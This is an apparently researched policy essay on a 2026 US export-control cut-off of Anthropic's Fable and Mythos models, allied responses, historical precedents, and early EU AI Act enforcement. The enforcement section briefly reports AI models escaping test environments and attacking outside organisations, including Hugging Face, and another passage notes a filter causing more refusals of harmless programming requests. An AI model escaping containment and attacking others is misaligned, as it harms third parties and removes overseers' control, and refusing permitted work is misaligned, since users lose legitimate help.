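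Some people suspected that the order was a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon was already in court with the company over the military use of its models, and the day after the order Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted online about having thrown the company out of his building. The Cato Institute argued that if the danger was real, the government should have restricted other companies' models too. Two weeks later the government held back a model from OpenAI, which makes a grudge against Anthropic less convincing as the sole explanation.

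### What allies did

*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that British officials spent the weekend after the order telephoning Washington to seek an exemption. A source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, and American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone than for particular allies. Keir Starmer's spokesman denied to Politico that Britain had made any such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, a Russian summary of the coverage. Both accounts could be true if officials sounded out the White House without asking formally, as governments often do to avoid a public refusal.

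According to the same summary, an American official told the *New York Post* that exemptions even for G7 allies would make no sense. The government's own reasoning supported this, since a Chinese agent could have reached the model through a British account. But nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous, because an agent could have used an American account just as well, and the order as written left Americans free to use both models.

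The European Commission protested publicly through its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who argued that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", in remarks first reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that the Commission began to assess the practical effects on European users. Regnier also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. Canada's prime minister drew a similar lesson about relying on a few powerful American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

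The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised with Lutnick the idea of giving "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. On the last day, the leaders had lunch with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei and Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, but the lunch produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

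Emmanuel Macron, the French president and G7 host, warned that American companies would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, shared his concern. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was gentler. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that she described European use of the best models as a mutual interest and praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. In a joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs. They did not agree on a trusted-partners scheme.

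### The controls come off

Lutnick himself used the phrase "trusted partners" in a second letter on 26 June, nine days after the summit, but none of the partners was foreign. He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of about 100 American companies and federal agencies, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer could now use Mythos 5 at an American utility on the list, but not at a French one. Fable remained unavailable to everyone because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet approved its return, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026).

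The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step, and it proved to be one. Software developer Willison (2026) suggests in the blog post *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic changed its subscription plans because Sol was competing so strongly with Fable by mid-July.

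The GPT-5.6 episode may matter more to allies than its brevity suggests. To stop Anthropic, Lutnick had to read an old statute broadly, and a court might one day rule that he read it too broadly. OpenAI held its model back because officials asked it to, as Planet Labs had done with its pictures of Iran. A ruling that hosted access is not an export would therefore not have helped foreign customers waiting for GPT-5.6.

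On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both of Anthropic's models. His letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments also included earlier access for officials to important new models, staff to work beside the government's testers and computing power for government research. The company had also trained a better filter to deal with Amazon's finding, but it also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

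On 1 July, Fable returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as possible. Mythos 5 was back only for the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could have it.

### Did allied pressure make a difference?

Talks between Anthropic and the government appear to have settled the matter. The company's technical staff met officials almost every day from 12 June, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. On 15 June, while the leaders were gathering at Evian, the engineers were at the Commerce Department with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick lifted the controls on terms that cover what Anthropic would do for the US government and include no promise to any ally. HSF Kramer draws the lesson for other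 companies that cooperation may work faster than a lawsuit.

The sequence of events also counts against allied influence. The summit ended on 17 June, and nothing changed for foreign users until the end of the month. Lutnick made his first concession to American organisations. The final reversal applied worldwide, as officials had predicted when they refused Britain special treatment, and Fable came back even to countries that had not lobbied.

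Allied complaints may still have had a small effect. Lutnick heard them in person at Evian and signed all three letters, and a commerce secretary would understand Macron's warning about the damage to American companies. But nobody involved has credited the allies with the outcome, and Anthropic had stronger reasons of its own to settle. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to go public. Bove points out that the government's ability to turn off Anthropic's products at will was an obvious problem for that plan.

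### Proof of dependence or a clumsy safety measure?

Many people in Britain took the order as proof that their access to frontier AI depends on the White House. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, complained that the country had lost the most advanced AI through "a decision taken in another country". In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) warned that British companies building on American models would always be a step behind if such blocks became frequent. In July a parliamentary committee told ministers that researchers could lose key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). A University of Surrey paper recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts.

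The other reading is that Washington made a clumsy attempt at safety and soon regretted it. City AM reports that officials had not meant to single out Britain or Europe and had wanted to force Anthropic to withdraw the models while they examined the danger. This fits the earlier report that they first asked Amodei to pull Fable voluntarily. On this view, they used an export-control letter because it was the quickest legal tool available, and the order applied to foreigners because export law does. If so, the 18 days show how much the United States hurts itself by cutting off its customers, and allies can expect it to hesitate next time.

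The cut-off was probably a clumsy measure rather than an attempt to win concessions from allies, since no American official is known to have asked an ally for anything in return for access. But its quick reversal is little guide to how long Washington would tolerate a cut-off that hurt only foreigners. Anthropic had to switch Fable off for Americans too, and American companies, agencies and security experts were among those who wanted it back.

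The restriction on Mythos 5 was the closest the episode came to a cut-off that applied only to foreigners, and it was the part that lasted longest. After 26 June the approved American organisations had access to the model but foreign partners did not, and they were still waiting when Fable returned worldwide. The example is imperfect, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and any government would be slower to release it.

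In August, two months after the cut-off, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across British government departments, ordered an urgent study of the harm to the economy and to cybersecurity if Britain lost access to new American models, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. The study could help ministers judge how much a guarantee of access is worth. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, drawing on the same report, quotes an official who thought that even a few weeks without a new model would be harmful, because businesses start planning around each one as soon as it appears.

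Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the United States could use control over access as leverage, but he found the June episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic could not shut out foreigners without shutting out everyone. That may no longer be true. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order, as HSF Kramer notes. With that information, Anthropic could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. By September it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States, and even Britain's AI Security Institute had not received it for testing.

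## What do earlier American technologies show about allied access?

The United States has withheld advanced technology from its allies before and has sometimes relented. One reading of this history is that allies regain access to a technology once they can do without American help. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, describes Britain's nuclear weapons this way. American help stopped after the Second World War and resumed in the 1950s, after Britain had developed its own technology. If this reading is right, an ally denied American AI should build a substitute even at great expense, because having one would restore its access to the original. Researchers usually look to nuclear history for such lessons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on it. But encryption, satellite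 navigation and combat aircraft are useful checks, because access to each turned out differently.

### Nuclear weapons

Britain began ahead of the United States in developing the atomic bomb. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a bomb would need only a moderate amount of enriched uranium, and in 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to build one. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British were then unenthusiastic about President Roosevelt's proposal for a joint project because they thought their science was better. A year later the American programme had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned Winston Churchill that the country's early research was "a dwindling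 asset". Churchill and Roosevelt met at Quebec in August 1943 and agreed to pool the work, and each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent.

The partnership ended soon after the war. In 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that it would continue, but he told nobody in his government, and after his death American officials could not find their copy of the document. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which led to the arrest of the British physicist Alan Nunn May, then hardened opinion in Congress against sharing atomic secrets. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It made passing "restricted data" to foreigners a crime, with a maximum penalty of death, and made no exception for Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

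British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own atomic bomb. By 1951 the government had spent roughly £100 million on the project without telling Parliament. In 1949 American officials offered Britain a cheaper option, access to bombs in the United States if it cut back its own programme. Britain rejected the terms as unworthy of a first-class power. Hopes of a compromise ended in February 1950 with the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who headed theoretical physics in the British programme.

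Britain tested an atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, but the test gained it little access to American nuclear secrets. Four weeks later the United States tested a thermonuclear device about 400 times as powerful, and the congressional committee that oversaw atomic policy saw little benefit in sharing secrets with a country still several years behind. Congress slightly loosened the legal limits on sharing in 1954. In 1956 President Eisenhower offered Britain technology for nuclear submarines, then withdrew the offer after the committee objected.

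The change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans suddenly doubted their technical lead. Within a week Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister and a wartime friend of Eisenhower's, wrote to him suggesting that the two countries pool their efforts. In their joint statement of 25 October, the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (American Presidency Project, 1957), Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Act. A newspaper report from the following week, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, quotes the *New York Times* as writing that the administration would fight for the change "with the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik".

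Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test took place on 8 November, two weeks after Eisenhower's promise, so it cannot have prompted the promise. Earlier tests in May and June had produced disappointing yields. But the successful test mattered when Congress decided who should benefit. Eisenhower had wanted discretion to cooperate with all the NATO allies, but Congress allowed the transfer of weapon parts and bomb material only to a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", a condition which only Britain met. The wording remains in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told Macmillan that the amendments were satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted", according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement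 on 3 July 1958, nearly 12 years after the McMahon Act.

British capability also made the exchange useful to the Americans. When the two countries' weapon designers met in Washington that August, the Americans described nine of their designs and the British described seven. One of the British designs interested the Americans enough that Britain changed its test programme to try it.

An ally needed its own bomb to become a full nuclear partner of the United States, but Washington also had to want the partnership. Historians attribute Britain's access to more than its capability. Brown gives much of the credit to Sputnik and to Macmillan's handling of Eisenhower, and blames the earlier failures on spies, secret agreements and leaders who misjudged each other. Scientists and defence officials in both countries had also stayed in touch and argued for years that the McMahon Act was a mistake.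 France is the best evidence that a bomb was not enough. It tested one in February 1960, but the record of a 1961 hearing in the US Congress describes the agreement then proposed for France as similar to those with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had tested a bomb. American officials began to help French weapon designers only in the 1970s, and did so in secret.

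The agreement soon made Britain dependent in a new way. Adapting an American warhead cut the cost of one British bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000. Savings like that left Britain little reason to keep developing a full range of its own designs. It gave up its own long-range missile in 1960 and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt, which the United States cancelled in 1962. Macmillan had to negotiate urgently for Polaris submarine missiles instead, and Britain's present Trident missiles are also American. Britain tested its warheads in Nevada from 1962 until President George H. W. Bush halted testing there in 1992.

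NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) concludes from British government papers that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958. From 1965 until the early 1970s, for example, no president authorised new exchanges, and some technical discussions stopped. Britain had built a substitute, used it to regain access, and then let much of the substitute lapse because access was cheaper.

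### Encryption

Of these technologies, encryption was the easiest for outsiders to develop without the United States. Modern encryption methods emerged in the 1970s, largely from published mathematics, and any competent programmer could turn them into software. The US government nonetheless treated strong encryption as a munition. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits, while Americans could use 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had 2^88 times as many as the export version. In 1995, a French student used spare time on ordinary workstations to break the 40-bit encryption in an exported web browser in about eight days.

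The substitute cost foreigners almost nothing. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it spread abroad so quickly that the US government investigated him for exporting munitions. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

The government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. It moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary controls in 1996, made exceptions for banks and online merchants, and in January 2000 lifted most of the limits on key length. Allied diplomacy played little part in these changes, and some allies had restrictions of their own. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the controls failed because encryption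 was freely available, so they put American companies at a disadvantage without any real gain in security. Those companies lobbied hard. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, would have had to register as an arms dealer to publish his code online, and in 1996 he won a ruling that source code is protected speech.

The weakened export versions did lasting harm, including to Americans. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade encryption, 15 years after the US relaxed the rules that had created it.

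### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is closer to hosted AI, because foreigners use a signal that the US government can alter. Until 2000 the Air Force deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that positions could be wrong by about 100 metres, and reserved the accurate one for American and allied forces. Europeans could use GPS for free but had no say in how the United States ran it.

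The European Union began planning its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 1999. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers that Galileo's signals might interfere with those that GPS would provide for NATO forces. European governments approved the money for development in March 2002 anyway. Two years later the two sides compromised. The EU kept Galileo but made the change that mattered most to the American armed forces, moving its main public signal so that they could jam it on a battlefield without jamming their own.

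The EU's Galileo system began initial services in December 2016, eight years late. Its first test satellite had flown in December 2005, and private investors dropped out in 2007. The initial constellation cost about €10 billion. Few others could have copied GPS. Apart from the United States and the EU, only Russia and China have global satellite navigation systems.

The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal before Europe's Galileo system had a single satellite, so the timing doesn't fit the idea that a substitute forces Washington to open up. Washington had announced in 1996 that it would end the practice within a decade, and President Clinton ended it on 1 May 2000. By then users could correct most of the error with ground stations, and a better signal helped American manufacturers sell receivers. The prospect of a European rival may have added to the pressure. Galileo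 later gave Europeans a backup. A phone can use both systems at once, so Europeans kept GPS but no longer rely on it alone.

That insurance belongs to the EU. After Britain voted to leave, the EU's rules excluded it from work on Galileo's secure signal for governments and armed forces. The British government therefore began designing its own system, at an expected cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but abandoned it in 2020. An ally that cannot build a substitute may just exchange one supplier for another.

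### Combat aircraft

In 1997 Congress barred the sale of the F-22, the most capable American fighter, to any foreign government. Japan wanted to buy it and could afford it, but Congress kept the ban, mainly to protect the aircraft's stealth technology. The manufacturer finished the last of 195 aircraft in 2011, and that December Japan chose the F-35, which the United States had designed from the start to share.

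No ally could make an equivalent of the F-22. Japan flew a small stealth demonstrator in 2016 and has since merged its fighter programme with those of Britain and Italy. The three countries hope to have an aircraft in service in 2035, 30 years after the F-22. By 2024 Britain alone had budgeted more than £12 billion for its share over a decade. The United States never lifted its ban on exporting the F-22, even after production ended.

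Eight allies gained access to the F-35 by contributing about $4.4 billion towards development costs of more than $40 billion, and many of their companies make parts for it. These contributions gave them some influence. When Britain threatened in 2006 to withdraw unless it could operate and upgrade its aircraft independently, the United States gave assurances that satisfied the British government, but the United States later confirmed that no partner would receive the full source code. Contributing also did not make access permanent. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, one of the eight, from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish companies were making hundreds of the aircraft's parts.

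### What carries over to AI

The division between the F-22 and the F-35 may be the closest guide to how Washington will treat frontier models. The Economist article predicts a similar hierarchy, in which the United States keeps the strongest capabilities for itself, offers allies the next best and sells a weakened version to everyone else. *Europe 2031*, an essay on the future of AI, predicts much the same, according to the New Statesman (2026), and puts Britain in the top group because it belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The treatment of Fable and Mythos since the June order fits the prediction of tiers, but Britain's testers were not in the top group in September, despite the country's Five Eyes membership.

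Encryption is the most hopeful precedent for allies, but hosted models are harder to copy. Bristows points to two differences. A developer can refuse a customer's requests, whereas nobody could stop a person who already had a copy of PGP from using it, and a frontier model usually needs a data centre to run. The Economist article estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. Open-weight models follow the frontier, usually by several months, but that delay can be decisive in cybersecurity, because an attacker can break in if their newer model finds one flaw that the defender's model missed.

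The nuclear comparison is weakest on speed. A British bomb design from 1958 remained useful for many years, and a navigation satellite lasts for a decade or more. But Mythos 5 had a successor within about three months, as *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) notes. If an ally took even two years to match Mythos 5, Americans would have replaced it long before. Britain had a similar experience in 1952, when the United States tested a hydrogen device four weeks after the first British bomb test. To show "substantial progress" in AI, an ally would have to keep catching up and bear the costs again with every generation of models.

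Private ownership makes a permanent American monopoly less likely. The US government owned the secrets that the McMahon Act protected, and no company lost customers when it stopped sharing them. With AI, the heads of private companies make the important decisions about release, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* observes. These companies want foreign customers, and Anthropic says that 80% of its consumer use is outside the United States. The government wants those sales too, and Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the June order damaged the government's own campaign to export American AI. American software companies also wanted foreign sales in the 1990s, and they did more than any ally to end the limits on encryption exports. But revenue protects access to mass-market models such as Fable better than access to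 sensitive ones such as Mythos 5. Congress was similarly willing to forgo Japanese orders for the F-22.

In October 2026 the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to newspaper reports relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Britain had not built a rival model in the meantime, so an ally can sometimes regain access without developing a substitute. Such access may not last as long as Britain's nuclear partnership, which rests on a treaty that is now 68 years old and that the two governments extended indefinitely in 2024. No treaty covers frontier models, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after lifting the June controls.

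## Can allies enforce their own rules on American developers?

Allies can set conditions on what American companies sell in allied countries, but they cannot decide whom those companies may serve. The European Union is the ally most likely to succeed in enforcing such conditions. It has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, long experience of fining American technology companies, and the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers any developer offering a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. By early December 2026, the EU had used the Act to demand information from American developers, but had not fined any of them or taken a model off the market.

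### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act concerns AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose models, including the American frontier models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that every developer of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the material used to train it.

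The Act adds heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations does so. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

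The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. The percentage is lower than under the EU's privacy law (4%) or the Digital Markets Act (10%). The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, also has powers that may matter more than fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can demand documents, test a model itself if the documents are inadequate, order the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

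The Act describes these duties in general terms, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with more detailed ways of meeting them. Developers that don't sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. About 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

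Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the European Commission's list of signatories. These gaps matter less because the three companies with the strongest public models have all signed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration described this incentive as forcing American companies to sign.

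### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

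Two accidents presented a harder case. OpenAI revealed in July that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

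Both developers gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

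The companies have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, argued that the exemption ends when a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, since a model that is breaking into a company is no longer in a contained experiment. But the exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and a developer doesn't do that when its model hacks a company. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The courts may have to decide whether the exemption covers these incidents.

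The same limit applies to models released only in the United States, such as Mythos 5.1. The AI Office has little basis for demanding to test a model that its developer does not offer in the EU, even if an attacker could one day use it against European networks. American export controls could also conflict with a European demand for access. Between 12 and 30 June, for example, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let European officials test Fable or Mythos 5.

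The AI Office is also small. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe. They have to assess companies that each employ thousands of people and release new models every few months.

### The Brussels effect and its limits

The EU's influence could extend beyond its market through the "Brussels effect". Anu Bradford, a Columbia University law professor, coined the phrase in 2012 for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because it is cheaper to make one product than several. The effect is strongest when a company cannot afford to abandon European customers and cannot easily make a separate version for them.

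Frontier models partly meet the second condition. A developer trains one very expensive model for the whole world, so a rule about training data or safety testing also affects the model Americans use. Other duties are easy to confine to Europe, because a company can label AI-generated pictures or switch off a feature only for customers there. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for the AI Act's safety rules than for its labelling rules.

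It is hard to prove that the effect has changed how American developers behave. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published their own safety policies before the code of practice existed, and in September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such policies. A developer that tests its models more thoroughly in 2026 may be responding to EU rules, California's law or its own concerns.

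Companies can also avoid European rules by holding a product back. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while it dealt with questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025, about six months after their American launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Meta's licence barred companies based in the EU from using the 2024 Llama models that could interpret images. The companies were objecting to privacy and competition laws, but they could also hold products back over the AI Act.

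A threat to withhold a product works only if Europeans would lose more than the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Few companies want to give up such a large market permanently. A threat to delay a product is more believable, and delays now do Europeans more harm than they used to. Waiting four months for Bard did little harm, but a bank that waits four months for a model that finds software flaws is exposed to attackers who already have such a model.

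Europe's growing dependence also weakens the AI Office's most severe sanction, which is to force a developer to withdraw a frontier model. Doing so would cut off European users, as the US Commerce Department did in June. The Office could probably remove one American model while two close rivals remained available. But it could not credibly threaten all three developers at once, and they could exploit this by objecting to the same rule together.

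### Pressure from Washington

The US government has tried to weaken foreign digital rules since the start of President Trump's second term. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. That August he wrote on social media that countries with digital taxes or rules would face new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. This was an explicit attempt to use allies' dependence on AI hardware to change their laws, though Trump named no country and Washington is not known to have withheld chips from an ally for this reason.

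Most of the pressure has come through trade. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and confirmed that it would not introduce fees for using telecoms networks. The Commission insisted that the deal did not cover its digital laws. In November the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, visited Brussels and linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in those laws.

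In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Later that month the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation, two of them British. The bans concerned social media, not frontier AI, but officials who enforce the AI Act could reasonably fear the same treatment. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission still opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok.

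The United States and the EU used to discuss such disputes in the Trade and Technology Council, which was set up in 2021 and lapsed after Trump returned to office. Officials have since talked about a new technology dialogue. It could prevent misunderstandings, but it would also let American officials press privately for gentler enforcement, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded.

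The threats grew in 2026. Ingham's (2026) *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* reported that Trump made this threat in June against any country with a digital services tax. In November, António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed reopening talks on an EU-wide tax on companies with more than €750 million in global revenue and at least €50 million in Europe. The State Department objected at once. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* also describes resistance within the EU, where such a tax needs unanimous agreement and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. If the proposal fails, Washington may get the credit even though Ireland could have blocked the tax alone.

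### Why the EU delayed part of the Act

The same problem of attribution arises with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the member states gave their final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus also adds a ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

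The timing makes American pressure a plausible cause of the proposed delay to the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, still opposed a delay in September 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). In November, after repeated American complaints about European digital rules, the Commission proposed one. The *Financial Times* reported that month that the Trump administration and large technology companies had been pushing for changes.

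European companies had also been pushing for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They could cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which warned that heavy regulation was holding back the continent's technology companies. During the negotiations on the Omnibus, Germany led a group of governments seeking even larger exemptions for industrial products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* interprets the delay as part of a wider turn among American allies from regulating AI towards using it to revive slow economies.

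There was also a practical reason for the delay. Companies were supposed to prove compliance by following technical standards, but the full set was not due until late 2026, after the rules would have taken effect. Many governments had not set up the bodies that would enforce the rules, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be. Mondaq therefore calls the reason operational rather than political, and a German lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* considered the delay inevitable. Virkkunen had said in September that the standards and authorities must be ready, so American pressure is not necessary to explain this change of mind.

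American pressure probably made a delay to the AI Act easier to propose, but Europe's worries about growth and its own lack of preparation would likely have produced one anyway. The best evidence is that the EU delayed the high-risk rules, which apply to many European banks, hospitals and machine makers. It let enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which apply mainly to American developers, begin on schedule. The Omnibus also clarified the AI Office's authority over systems that a developer builds on its own model. If the aim had been to please Washington, the EU would have delayed the rules for general-purpose models instead.

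The delay could still help American companies that sell high-risk systems, and it may lead to further changes. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. Businesses that wanted the high-risk rules cut back will have another chance to push for that before December 2027.

### Britain and the Tech Prosperity Deal

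Britain, which has a smaller market than the EU and no equivalent of the AI Act, has relied more on good relations with Washington. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes a commitment to work together on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". American companies announced £31 billion of investment in British technology alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure.

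The document is a memorandum of understanding and binds neither government. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* argues that ministers like such memoranda because they sound important without containing real commitments. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that courting American companies could weaken Britain's power to regulate them.

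The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, less than three months after signing it. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) attributes the breakdown to disputes over British limits on American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. None of these disputes was about frontier AI. A commentary in The National (2026) argues that Washington could keep adding demands because Britain was so anxious to save the deal. Some cooperation on technology continued despite the suspension, and Britain joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips and AI, in the same month.

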